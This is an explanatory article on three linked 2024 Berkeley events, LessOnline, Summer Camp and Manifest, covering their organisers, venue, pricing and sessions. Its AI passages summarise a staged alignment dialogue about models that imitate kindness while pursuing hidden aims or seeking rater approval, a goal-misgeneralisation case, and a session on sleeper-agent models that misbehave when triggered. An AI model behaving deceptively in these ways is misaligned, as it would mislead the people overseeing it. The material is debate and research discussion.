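# LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest at Lighthaven in 2024

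## How the three events came to be planned together

LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest were three linked events held from 31 May to 9 June 2024 at Lighthaven, an event campus in Berkeley, California. LessOnline was a weekend festival for bloggers and their readers, and Manifest was a festival about forecasting the following weekend. Summer Camp ran on the days between, with activities organised by the people who stayed on. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure owned the campus and ran LessOnline, while a separate team ran Manifest and paid Lightcone to use the site. The two groups shared Summer Camp.

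### The organisations

Lightcone grew out of the team behind LessWrong, a web forum that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The forum is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose group of writers and readers who try to improve their own reasoning with ideas from probability theory and psychology. They discuss a wide range of subjects, including obesity and US shipping law, but the biggest topic on the site is artificial intelligence and its effect on humanity's long-term future, as Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in a fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). Many rationalists fear that companies will build AI systems that no one can control and that could kill everyone. Habryka shares this fear and asks donors to judge Lightcone largely by how much it reduces the risk.

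Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, shares people and concerns with the rationalist community. Habryka ran the first EA Global, the movement's main conference.

Manifest came from another part of the same community, centered on Manifold, a prediction market website that Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded in 2021. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the price implies about a 30% chance of a win. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects an average payout of 40 cents per contract, so they have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 20% has a reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling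 balance, so enthusiasts read it as a pooled forecast, though a rough one when few people trade. Manifold's users bet a play currency called mana, and anyone can open a market, even on whether a particular user will read *War and Peace* this year.

Chen also started Manifund, a nonprofit that makes grants. Two journalists for *The Guardian* described it as a prediction market run by Manifold. *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), in the magazine Quillette, corrected them, describing Manifund as a grant programme fully independent of the company. Manifold and Manifund both put their names to Manifest 2024.

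### A hotel full of nooks

Lightcone came to own a campus because of what LessWrong's users told it. In interviews they kept naming two obstacles to their work, finding collaborators and getting good feedback, and new website features could do little about either. The team ran an office space in downtown Berkeley for a year or two. It then bought a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, with the people who had built the forum managing the construction. (The estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, later tried to recover grants from Lightcone, but according to Habryka FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven.)

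Lightcone's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* describes seven buildings, including the Atrium and the Guesthouse, which is a block away from the rest. The buildings have more than thirty bedrooms, and indoor sessions can hold up to about 60 people. The gardens around one building, the Bayes House, can hold more than 200.

Those room sizes would be unusual in a conference centre. Habryka wanted two to six people to be able to talk easily in a relaxed setting, with some privacy from other groups, and wanted anyone to be easy to find. So the team put nooks all over the campus, indoors and outdoors, most of them comfortable for no more than about eight people. Habryka argued that people at ordinary conferences do much of their talking standing in hallways, where nothing limits the size of a group, so conversations grow to twenty people or more. In a nook, the ninth person has nowhere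 to sit, and the group tends to split. Habryka took much of this approach from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose *A Pattern Language* catalogues designs for communal spaces.

Raymond Arnold, who helped to run LessOnline, explained in May 2024 why Lighthaven might also suit a big festival. Lightcone had hosted several private retreats of around 60 people, and Arnold thought guests there were unusually likely to meet someone worth several hours of conversation. The hope was to keep most of that feeling with 200 to 400 people on site. If the layout worked, hundreds of guests could be nearby while each small group had its own fire pit and a whiteboard within reach. Arnold still expected to lose something, because with open tickets a given stranger is less likely to be someone you want to talk to. Arnold also told readers to allow for an organiser's incentive to say nice things.

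The same thinking shaped how guests would find each other. Large conferences often use Swapcard, an app for booking meetings. Arnold found it good for packing in half-hour appointments but disliked the job-fair mood that came with it. LessOnline would instead have one long shared document where people could write down the questions on their minds, and others could comment or ask to talk.

Guests seem to have liked Lighthaven. Conferences there that asked attendees to rate the venue got an average of 9.4 out of 10, a figure Habryka gave while asking for donations. The ratings measure enjoyment, and it was harder to tell whether the campus led to better research and writing. Habryka thought it would take another two or three years to know.

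Meanwhile the campus had to earn money. In 2024 it brought in about $1.8 million, against $1.6 million in upkeep, staffing and taxes and another $1 million in mortgage interest. Lightcone therefore rented to a wide range of groups, quoting roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, with discounts for work it thought did good. For many organisations it already knew, Lightcone set the rent halfway between its own estimated extra cost and the most the organiser said it would pay. If an event cost Lightcone an extra $60,000 to host and the organiser would pay up to $120,000, the rent would be $90,000.

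### From one weekend to ten days

The first Manifest took place at Lighthaven on 22–24 September 2023. Chen thought of it in May, at a meetup there for readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, and asked Habryka whether a conference would be possible. Chen wrote in *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, Manifold's organisers' notes, that the event happened only because Lighthaven existed. Chen and Saul Munn, a college freshman, were the whole planning team until a month before the event, and worked in their spare time. Chen put about 70% of that effort into contacting guests and pleading with them to come, including some who knew nothing about forecasting.

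The announcement, *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold* (2023), gave a sample day: an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, a contest in rough numerical estimation, a panel of forecasting company founders, and a murder mystery with a betting market. Attendees could also run their own sessions, an idea Chen had taken from an earlier conference. On the website of Manifest (2024), the organisers put attendance at about 250. The feedback form drew 152 responses, with a median score of 10 out of 10. People who enjoyed the event may have been more likely to respond, but about 60% of attendees did.

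Arnold was among those who came to like Manifest. Its theme was making predictions and betting on them, but any other subject was welcome too. He liked that it did not present itself as a gathering of people saving the world.

Manifold came back to Lightcone and asked to run Manifest again in 2024, this time with a summer camp before or after it. Lightcone liked the idea and decided to add a related festival of its own, LessOnline, on the weekend before Manifest, with the camp filling the days between the two.

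The two teams had somewhat different hopes for the longer stay. Manifest's organisers believed that people who meet repeatedly are more likely to become friends or start working together. They called the longer stay an experiment and wondered whether ten days might do far more for this than two or three. Arnold wanted to see what a temporary campus would be like with a festival at each end and a quieter stretch in the middle. Ben Pace, who announced the new festival for Lightcone on 26 March, also expected a number of people to travel for both weekends, and they would need somewhere to be in between.

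Pace (2024), in *LessOnline (May 31—June 2, Berkeley, CA)*, called LessOnline a rationalist conference. Arnold thought the name was a mistake because it made the event sound like the LessWrong conference, when the aim was wider. LessWrong had grown up among economics bloggers, science bloggers and New Atheists, many of whom had since gone their own way, and Arnold pictured a family reunion for all of them and the writers they had influenced. In the *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread* (2024), Pace wrote that the festival was meant to celebrate rationalists, readers and writers of rational fiction (in which characters reason their way through a world with consistent rules), and bloggers who were working out a whole view of the world in public.

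### Who ran what, and who paid

| Event | Dates in 2024 | Organisers | Lightcone's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessOnline | 31 May to 2 June | Lightcone | Organiser and host |
| Summer Camp | 3 to 7 June | Lightcone and the Manifest team | Joint organiser and host |
| Manifest | 7 to 9 June | Manifold and Manifund | Landlord |

LessOnline was Lightcone's own venture. Its staff planned the weekend and sold tickets to cover the costs. Pace wrote that for Summer Camp, both teams were offering housing on the campus, food, and help for anyone who wanted to run something. Manifest's organisers advertised the week as Manifest Summer Camp.

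Chen, Munn and Rachel Weinberg, an engineer and cofounder of Manifund, ran Manifest. All three worked at Manifund. Their money came from tickets, sponsors and a dozen individual supporters, including the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares. Weinberg, who is married to Chen, described Chen's principles in *Manifesting Manifest* (2024): everyone should be invited, all attendees should contribute, all activities should be allowed and all information should be public. This team was responsible for the guest list, while Lightcone rented them the venue. Someone writing on Lighthaven's behalf in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, said that, barring very exceptional cases, the campus would rent to whoever paid enough to make it worthwhile, and that it had made money on Manifest even after counting staff time. The writer added that renting out the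 space was no endorsement, since Lighthaven might well host teams working to make AI companies' systems more powerful, whose actions the writer condemned more than those of almost any other group.

In practice, the separation was less clear. The same commenter thought Manifest was great and would have subsidised it. Weinberg thanked six of the Lighthaven team by first name, including "Oli", "Ben" and "Ray". Manifest's website sold passes to all three events and directed parents to LessOnline's site for child tickets and daycare. A visitor with the full pass could easily have thought the ten days were one event with one host.

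### Tickets

A standard Manifest ticket cost $399 in the spring, and the organisers planned to raise the price to $499 on 13 May. The price of LessOnline was due to rise from $400 to $500 on the same date, and that of Summer Camp by $100. Anyone who bought all three together got $200 off. Students paid half price for Manifest, and buyers could get a refund for any reason up to a week after the festival, according to the Manifest (2024) ticket page.

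Lightcone priced LessOnline tickets at $400 minus one cent for each point of the buyer's LessWrong karma, a score that rises when other members vote for a user's posts and comments. A user with 10,000 karma paid $300, while one with 500 saved only $5, so the formula mainly benefited the forum's most prolific writers. Manifest offered 10% off its main ticket to anyone who sent 20,000 mana to the festival's account on Manifold. This used up the mana, whereas claiming the LessOnline discount did not reduce a user's karma.

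Lightcone drew up a public list of bloggers it wanted and offered them free tickets. Pace had sent about 80 emails by the time a commenter asked about it. The list on the website included both people who had agreed to come and people who had only been invited, with a different colour for each group. A LessWrong member who posts as Elizabeth, and who was on the list, called this misleading and "mildly manipulative". Arnold partly agreed but did not think the problem serious enough to push for a change, and Elizabeth worried less after most of those who responded said they found the list clear. Another member said that seeing others get free invitations had made the festival less attractive. Pace was sorry to hear this but defended the list, saying it had helped to launch a new event and showed what sort of writing the event was for.

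## LessOnline and Summer Camp, 31 May to 7 June

### Whom LessOnline was for

Ben Pace hoped LessOnline would bring together rationalists, fans of rational fiction and bloggers, though he said this list was incomplete. He wrote in the *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread* that some of the rationalists were looking for a theory of good decisions, and others for rules of thumb that keep a discussion on track.

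Fans of rational fiction like plots that depend on, say, a rough calculation of how much steel would stop a magical blast. Their Reddit forum had 25,000 subscribers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had drawn 37,000 reviews on FanFiction.net, at one time the most of any work there. Pace had started reading *Worth the Candle*, by Alexander Wales, a month earlier and was already 220 chapters in.

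Pace and Arnold thought the bloggers' kind of long, earnest writing had been much more central to the internet before social media. They hoped to attract bloggers who wrote about economics, statistics, history and finance, as well as cartoonists and genetic enhancement researchers.

Lightcone offered free tickets to more than 100 writers, and most accepted, according to *LessOnline 2025 Early Bird Tickets on Sale* (2025), its advertisement for the following year's festival. Pace's original announcement listed 24 writers as attending. Lightcone later confirmed that many of them came, including Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the philosopher Agnes Callard, the economist Scott Sumner and Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the financial system. It also named the economist David Friedman and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who were not in the announcement. Katja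 Grace, Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares were in the announcement but not on the schedule or among the writers Lightcone later named. Lightcone named only some of the writers who came, so these three may have attended.

### A schedule that started almost empty

Lightcone arranged a few sessions in advance and left most of the schedule blank for anyone with a ticket to fill. LessOnline's posted schedule eventually had about 150 entries, counting repeats, spread over eight rooms and outdoor spaces. The sessions listed included a deadlifting lesson, a Friday night Shabbat service, a crash course in venture capital and "fight duncan about stuff", a reference to the writer Duncan Sabien. The schedule shows only what people planned, and some sessions may have changed or fallen through.

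Several sessions were for making something. Sarah Constantin offered to help people write their first "fact post", a blog post that starts with a factual question and tries to answer it with data rather than other people's opinions. Alicorn, a fiction writer, did the same for glowfic, in which authors take turns writing a story together. Pace was keen to try both.

Arnold had planned rationality exercises using *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. He called them "one-shot", presumably because players had to solve a puzzle on the first attempt. By the time of the festival, the schedule listed him for a "Metastrategy Workshop" instead, which may have included the game.

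Readers could also hear from bloggers they knew. Alexander, Sumner and Aaronson shared a session called "Scott Land". Gene Smith gave a talk on "superbabies", about using genetics to have healthier or more intelligent children. After a talk on recent advances in the field, someone asked what was holding the research back and how much money it would take to fix that. One attendee had expected the questions to turn into a political argument.

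When Lightcone asked guests for their favourite sessions, they most often named Saturday night's dance concert by the Fooming Shoggoths, the invented band behind an album of AI-generated songs that LessWrong had released on April Fools' Day. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. AI researchers jokingly call language models shoggoths because the models may be very strange behind their friendly manner. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities.

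Between sessions, guests could use the shared document of questions to find people to talk to. If several were interested in the same question, they could hold a small discussion in a nook.

### Does good behaviour show what an AI wants?

On Sunday 2 June, Zack Davis and John Wentworth performed a dialogue by Davis about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its script is the best record of what anyone said about AI at the festival. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, played the pessimist, Doomimir. Davis presumably played Simplicia, who is more hopeful. The dialogue was a sequel to Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, from earlier that year.

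In the original, Simplicia wants to discuss Doomimir's comparison between a language model and an alien actress. An actress can play a drunk without being drunk, and Doomimir argues that a model can likewise learn to predict what a kind person would write without being kind. If so, we can infer little about a model's goals from its good behaviour.

Simplicia answers with an experiment on arithmetic. Researchers trained a small neural network to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where 10 plus 4 makes 2. They gave it only some of the possible sums, then worked out how it got its answers. To predict the answers, the network had learned to add by placing the numbers around a circle and using the circle's geometry, which also gave the right answers to sums it had never seen. Simplicia asks why training on examples of good conduct couldn't work similarly. She doesn't need the model to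 feel kind, as long as it reliably does what a kind person would do.

Doomimir replies that kindness is messier than addition, which has a single correct rule. Many different rules could fit the same examples of kind behaviour but give different answers in a new situation. Simplicia counters this too, citing two programs that learned how English words relate to each other, using different code and different texts. Their results look unrelated at first, but they nearly match when each word is measured by its similarity to a shared set of other words. So even a messy task may have one natural solution.

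They then turn to a case where training went wrong. An AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI kept running to the right and ignored it. Simplicia finds this worrying but fixable, since moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to teach the AI to go for it. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure, because with a powerful enough AI there might be no second chance.

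Simplicia says that if a model has hidden aims, they should affect its behaviour in ways people can test. Doomimir doubts that we would survive every such test. A con man who repays a $5 loan may only be hoping to borrow more next time. Doomimir is making this claim about much more powerful systems, not about GPT-4, then a leading model. Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, and he expects this to favour a system that works out how to win approval rather than one that shares our values.

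Simplicia points out that neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when wrong labels outnumber correct ones by twenty to one, so perhaps raters' mistakes would also do only modest harm. But the digits result holds only if the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. Doomimir worries about mistakes that raters make consistently, where the most common answer could be wrong.

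### What the sequel added

The original breaks off just as Doomimir is about to give his evidence. Davis posted the sequel, *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the day after the performance. At the start, Simplicia is disappointed that the evidence is about human evolution and not AI. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but few people care about spreading their genes as such. They care about things like sex, sweets and their children's wellbeing. Doomimir calls evolution our only example of a training process that produced general intelligence, and because the result did not share the goal it was "trained" for, he expects the same of AI.

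Simplicia thinks breeding animals is a better comparison. People who bred dogs to be friendly mostly got friendly dogs. Doomimir points out that if you keep choosing the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop, you may end up with bullies that stop their neighbours from laying. Simplicia agrees that this can happen to a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. But she thinks AI developers have far more control than a breeder or evolution, because they can train a model on billions of examples of the output they want.

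She also defends training by human approval, which is a form of reinforcement learning. She argues that a model learns most of its skills by imitating human writing and that the approval stage only steers it, often with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned before. This would be less reassuring if the skills themselves came from reinforcement learning. AI companies have since made it a much bigger part of training, which weakens her argument.

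By the end, the two are arguing about how precisely we have to get an AI's goals right. Doomimir suggests that a good future might require getting 100 bits of information about those goals right, which by chance would be as likely as correctly calling 100 coin tosses in a row. Making models act more like humans might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that a wider range of goals would be good enough, just as a reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play could be worth having even if some of it were wrong.

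Readers on LessWrong liked the piece but raised objections in the comments on *The Standard Analogy*. One thought Davis had missed the main disagreement, over whether any sufficiently advanced AI must single-mindedly pursue a goal. Another agreed that the problem might turn out to be forgiving but called it "logical Russian roulette" to go ahead without finding out. A commenter writing in Simplicia's voice accepted much of Doomimir's view of the distant future, but argued that less powerful AI might do a lot of useful work first and that this should affect what people do now.

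In a later review of the piece, Davis admitted giving the less pessimistic side to the "idiot character" to explore doubts without having to defend them. Davis was more willing to own Simplicia's views in this dialogue than in any other in the series. Davis still thought the comparison with evolution was useful for newcomers, but complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, often made the comparison and stopped there.

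### Other sessions on AI

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had a question session and a session on "sleeper agents", AI models that behave well until something triggers them to misbehave. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, also had a question session and gave a talk called "Figuring out the future". Jesse Hoogland planned to introduce singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that may help explain what neural networks learn. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, screened his latest one.

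Some hosts focused more on how people should respond to AI. Steve Newman wanted to reduce polarisation in the debate. Jonas Vollmer and Yoav Tzfati's subject was how to invest if AI transforms the economy. On Saturday Ruby Bloom was due to lead a discussion on how to flourish in a doomed world, and Alex Campell to argue that worrying about AI doom is irrational. Nobody seems to have published recordings or detailed accounts of these sessions, so only the title and host are known for most of them.

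### How LessOnline went

Pace counted 270 attendees shortly before the festival. Lightcone eventually sold more than 300 tickets, and the invited writers probably brought the total above 350. Half the attendees came from outside California. Pace had expected the vast majority to live in the state, and so wasn't worried that LessOnline fell on the same weekend as an effective altruism conference in London.

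Guests gave the festival an average of 8.7 out of 10. Three quarters said they would come again, and 2% said they wouldn't. They praised the late-night conversations, the venue and the advice from writers they admired. Lightcone also published complaints about crowded rooms, sunburn and sessions that weren't worth attending, but it chose which complaints to include and was selling tickets for the next festival at the time.

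Guests also often complained that it was hard to find people for one-to-one conversations. The shared document was supposed to help with this, and one guest wanted a more complete version that was easier to use. Some people found plenty to talk about by chance, but others had come alone and struggled to join in.

A member of Lightcone's team later wrote that, as they understood the numbers, LessOnline broke even excluding staff time but lost money once staff time was included. The organizers hoped to make it much cheaper in future.

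### Summer Camp

The camp began on Monday 3 June. On its website, Manifest invited people to work and eat together by day, go to talks and workshops in the evening, and stay up late talking around the fire. Lightcone had sold more than 100 tickets for the week in advance, and Pace expected 20 to 30 people to live on site. He told one visitor from Australia that two or three days of paid work during the week would still leave time for the camp.

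The most ambitious activity was a trading bootcamp taught by Ricki Heicklen, who had traded at Jane Street for two and a half years. Heicklen had run bootcamps for high school students before but had never charged for one. When an organiser asked for one at the camp, Heicklen was busy with a huge puzzle hunt and agreed without much thought.

Heicklen explained the general method a few weeks later in an interview with McKenzie, *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen* (2024). Students start trading as soon as they walk in. The contract on the board will pay out the total number of siblings of everyone in the room. If a student buys at 28 and the total turns out to be 35, the student makes 7. Students know how many siblings they have and must guess about everyone else. Heicklen prefers this to real shares because students don't get distracted by what they know about a company.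 They also find out the right answer at the end and can see how good their guesses were.

The most important idea in the course is adverse selection. Suppose you offer to sell the sibling contract at 32, and a student with six siblings immediately buys it. The student had a good reason to think your price was too low. Traders should therefore expect the deals that others accept to be worse, on average, than they looked beforehand. In *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen* (2025), Heicklen later gave McKenzie the example of looking for parking in New York. A free space on a busy street often has a fire hydrant next to it. If it were a good space, someone would probably have taken it.

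Heicklen found it hard to teach students in a short course how much to stake on each trade, and advised them not to trade with their own money until they understood this. Heicklen advertised a later run in *Ricki Heicklen's Shortform* (2024), comparing the atmosphere to a mixture of a Jane Street internship, Manifest and the team contests at a children's summer camp.

The bootcamp grew into a company called Arbor, which ran six paid courses over the following year and eventually charged about $2,000 per student. Heicklen credited this mostly to the first interview with McKenzie, after which listeners started asking when they could sign up.

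Less information is available about the rest of the week. The camp had a hackathon. Arnold planned to run rationality workshops based on his current projects and to try out ideas for Solstice, the community's secular winter celebration, but no account of what he taught seems to be public.

### One attendee's week

One attendee, a regular at the fan convention Dragoncon, flew across the country for LessOnline and Summer Camp and wrote about it a month later. On the way to breakfast, five strangers invited the attendee to play Zendo, a logic puzzle in which players try to work out a hidden rule. That alone made the trip feel worthwhile. The attendee made more new personal connections in seven days than in the previous seven years, and gave two unplanned talks.

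Much of the praise was for how little attendees had to worry about. Food was always available, and Lighthaven supplied things like earplugs and sleep masks. One attendee felt free to think because there were no chores to remember. People left laptops unattended without fear of theft. Unlike at other conventions, the best part was talking to people between sessions.

There was too much going on for the attendee to do everything. They gave up on the puzzle hunt, went to the start of the hackathon but wrote no code, and dropped out of the trading bootcamp halfway through, because of exhaustion, clashes with other events and a badly stubbed toe. They called Heicklen a "fantastic teacher" but found the course dense and the teaching very fast. They also complained about overcrowded sessions, a lack of microphones and lecterns, hot dormitories and name badges that left out people's LessWrong usernames,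 and wanted Lightcone to record more talks. They guessed that 80 to 90% of the people there were men, and thought this was a pity.

People began to arrive for Manifest on Friday 7 June. The attendee, who was waiting for a flight home, met only a few of them, but they seemed less familiar and more like stereotypical "techbros". Someone who stayed for all three events had a different impression, writing in *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024) that many of the same people went to each one and talked about much the same things.

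## Manifest, 7 to 9 June

About 600 people came to Manifest, more than twice as many as in 2023 and within the organisers' target of 500 to 700. The first Manifest had advertised itself as a forecasting event but covered many other topics. Weinberg wrote that the team tried to be more honest this time and promised "predictions, markets, and mechanisms", which was broad enough to include a talk on genomics. Chen (2024), in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, compared Manifest's aims to those of a music festival or an anime convention.

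Chen guessed that 15 to 25% of attendees would call themselves effective altruists. Seliger (2024) wrote in *Manifest, the Manifold Markets nerd festival* that most attendees seemed to live in California, though a good number had come from Austin, Texas. Kalshi (2024), a prediction market company that sponsored the event, described the crowd in its newsletter as a mix of tech founders, political forecasters, "degenerate gamblers" and people who expect AI to end in disaster.

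### Talks, games and a night market

Manifold Markets' *Manifest Schedule* has about 200 entries, counting meals and repeats. The organisers arranged many of the largest sessions, and attendees added the rest. *Manifest x DC After Action Report*, from the team behind a spin-off in Washington, explains the advantage of this mixture. There is always a prepared talk on the main stage, so attendees can run odd sessions that might not succeed, and anyone who isn't interested can go to the talk.

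Many hosts planned something odd. Vivienne Bellerose, a professional gambler, offered one session on beating casinos and another on getting 28 free cruises from them. Michael Wheatley planned to tell the story of a historical event while the audience bet on how it would end. Sy Etirabys proposed a conversation in which people slowly earned tokens by attending and spent them to talk, and warned that it might be bad. Brendan Hurst scheduled more than a dozen slots for Blood on the Clocktower, a game of hidden identities. Chen invited people of any religion or none to walk to Catholic Mass on Sunday morning.

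On Saturday evening Weinberg ran a night market, where attendees could book a table to sell things, barter or offer tastings. The writer who defended the festival in Quillette saw people trading rare items there.

Some sponsors also took part in the programme. Kalshi gave everyone breakfast on Sunday and handed out vouchers at a trading workshop. Polymarket, another real-money prediction market, had its name on a poker tournament with six qualifying tables and a final. Sovereign, the "Gold sponsor", held office hours. Chen wrote that no effective altruist funder had sponsored Manifest.

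### Who counted as a special guest

Manifest's website featured 57 people, and Chen at first called them all speakers. He later apologised for speaking loosely, because they were "special guests", notable people whom the organisers thought attendees would like to meet. They got a different-coloured badge and an invitation to an off-campus dinner on Saturday night.

Most of the guests presented something, but Chen named nine from memory who gave no talk: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Katja Grace, Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares, Rob Miles, Clara Collier, Max Tabarrok, Sarah Constantin and Richard Hanania. A tenth guest, Regan Arntz-Gray, isn't on the schedule either. Most of the people who hosted sessions were ordinary ticket holders.

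Chen thought that only 10 to 15 of the 57 special guests had received help with housing or travel. Yudkowsky, Grace, Soares and Constantin had already paid for their tickets when the organisers contacted them. Other people got free tickets without being listed as special guests.

Chen had invited about 40 of the guests. He looked for people who had something interesting to share, would enjoy the festival and would appeal to its audience. Several of his choices, and a few of Stephen Grugett's, led to a public dispute.

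### Who would pay for a forecast?

James Grugett opened the programme on Friday afternoon with an optimistic talk. Manifold's original idea was to let anyone run a market and earn money from the trading fees. Manifold had used play money for regulatory reasons, but now hoped to offer cash prizes within a month under sweepstakes law.

In the text of the talk, *The Future of Prediction Markets*, his evidence was a market on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would survive re-entry. The user who created it put in 50,000 mana so that traders would have someone to bet against. Such subsidies are risky because traders can rush to take whatever is left once the answer is known. The user therefore closed the market before the re-entry and came out ahead for the first time, with a profit the user calculated to be worth about $1.40.

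Grugett thought the sum mattered less than the principle that a market could pay for itself, which would give people a reason to create more markets. When a question attracts too few traders, someone who wants the answer can add a subsidy, in effect buying a forecast. Grugett had spent 10,000 mana on a market about how many daily users Manifold would have in July.

On Saturday morning Robin Hanson, who helped to invent prediction markets, came to James Bailey's session on academic research and more or less took it over, because everyone wanted to ask him questions. Bailey recounted in *Woodstock for Nerds* that Hanson thought the field's biggest question was why demand for prediction markets was so low. Hanson wanted to know what kinds of demand existed and which was most likely to grow.

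Bailey had recently given possible reasons from a trader's point of view. Randomly chosen stocks earn about 7% a year on average, but randomly chosen bets in a prediction market earn nothing, and lose money after fees, because one trader's gain is another's loss. The markets are also small. On Kalshi, a $200 bet on whether June 2024 would be the hottest June ever could move the price by five cents. PredictIt, an older site, let each person put only $850 into a contract. If the contract cost 90 cents, the most they could win was about $94, which wouldn't pay for much research. Bailey had made a total return of 16% there since 2018 and thought this was mostly skill, but it was probably poor pay for the time.

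Big investors stay away from small markets, though, which leaves mistakes for well-informed traders to exploit. Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of Kalshi, said that the company's top ten or so traders were earning enough to trade full time. Kalshi was also considering paying interest on money tied up in long-running markets, where a trader who has to wait years for a payout could otherwise earn more from a savings account.

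Other hosts shared Hanson's concern. In a session called "Forecasting has not taken off. What should we do about it?", Javier Prieto planned to use live markets to estimate which remedies would help. Phil Hazelden doubted that some popular uses of prediction markets would work even in theory, and asked the audience to change his mind. Joseph Toles argued that to become efficient, the markets needed derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of other contracts.

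Hanson also joined a session on using prediction markets to help make decisions, one of their most ambitious uses. Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its chief executive. It could open one market on its future share price if the executive stays and another on the price if the executive goes, then cancel the bets in the market whose condition isn't met. If traders expect a higher price with a new executive, that is an argument for the change. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

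### Play money and the regulator

Manifold's users bet with play money, called mana, so a careless bet cost them nothing. The site's forecasts of the 2022 US midterm elections still compared surprisingly well with those of real-money markets. *Woodstock for Nerds* reports that Stephen Grugett admitted this could have been luck. He was surprised himself, and had lost a lot of mana by assuming that Polymarket was more accurate than his own site.

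A single election night is a weak test, since many of the results go the same way for the same reasons. Tom Bennett of Futuur, a site that runs the same questions with real money and play money, promised a better test based on more than 9,500 markets over six years. There was also a market on which kind of money would win, and Bennett planned to settle it during the talk, but the schedule doesn't give the result.

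Companies using real money in the US depended heavily on decisions by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures trading. The CFTC had proposed banning bets on elections. On Friday evening Jeremiah Johnson chaired a panel with Maxim Lott and Peter Hammon on the politics of the proposal and how prediction markets might become legal.

According to Bailey's notes, Lopes Lara said that the CFTC had approved everything Kalshi had sent it except election markets. The proposed rule would also cover contests, so if it passed, Kalshi would have to take down its Oscars and Grammys markets. She didn't expect it to pass in that form. Kalshi staff joked that when they got tired of the regulator they should launch futures on shallots, a reference to the long-standing US ban on trading onion futures.

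### Machines that forecast

Several sessions were about whether AI could do the forecasting. Danny Halawi planned to explain that language models were becoming competitive with people at predicting events but had not overtaken them, and to describe what it would take to close the gap. Metaculus, a forecasting site, announced a tournament for AI forecasters with $120,000 in prizes, and its staff helped attendees start building their own bots.

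Such systems are hard to test on past events because a model's training data may describe those events, so a correct answer may come from memory rather than prediction. Testing on future events means waiting for the outcomes. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested training a model only on text written before 2019, then testing whether it could predict Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine. A model trained only on text from before 1900 could be tested to see if it would reinvent quantum mechanics. Evans wanted to discuss whether this was feasible and how useful it would be.

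Dan Schwarz showed FutureSearch, a tool meant to give better answers the more time and money a user spends on a question. Josh Morrison spoke about how AI forecasts might help governments, including the agency that approves medicines.

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then, and Metaculus has gone on running tournaments that compare them with people.

### Pause AI, or accelerate?

At noon on Saturday, Holly Elmore and Brian Chau were scheduled to debate whether AI development should slow down or speed up. Elmore runs PauseAI US, which advocates pausing AI development. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit that is part of effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as quickly and freely as possible. Just before the debate, Chau had a session on the economics of envy in the same room.

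Chen had wanted this debate in particular because he knew people on both sides and was unsure which was right. He also hoped that meeting in person would remind opponents that the other side was human. Manifund was connected to one side as the fiscal sponsor of PauseAI US. A fiscal sponsor usually uses its own legal status to handle a group's donations.

Each speaker was supposed to defend a view, try to persuade the audience and look for points of agreement. Nobody seems to have published a recording or a detailed account, so it is unclear what either of them argued or whether they agreed on anything. The writer in Quillette recalled "a lively debate about AI development and safety", which was probably this one.

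An hour later Scott Alexander, Josh Rosenberg and Misha Glouberman discussed why people disagree so much about AI risk. Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which had brought together people with different views in a tournament and in a smaller collaboration between opponents, but neither had changed many minds. According to the session's description, intelligent people held strong views at both extremes, and the question was why these views were so resistant to change.

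Seliger thought that more people at Manifest were working on advancing AI than on making it safe. Both groups expected the near future to be very different from the present. He found that expectation odd in Berkeley, where hardly anyone seemed to have built anything since the 1970s.

### Turning worries into questions

Many of the other AI sessions were about making broad fears more precise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just published *Situational Awareness*, a long and confident set of predictions about AI. Raj Thimmiah organised a Saturday morning session to read and discuss it. In a session that evening, Shri Samson aimed to turn its claims into questions that forecasters could answer, such as whether the US government would nationalise AI companies or start its own version of the Manhattan Project.

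Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was due to explain the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out levels of safety precautions and requires stricter ones as models gain dangerous abilities. For a policy like this to work, the company has to recognise those abilities in time. Joshua Clymer's talk addressed a related problem, that a model's test score may be a poor guide to what it would do in the real world. Clymer thought forecasters could help to connect test scores to real-world behaviour.

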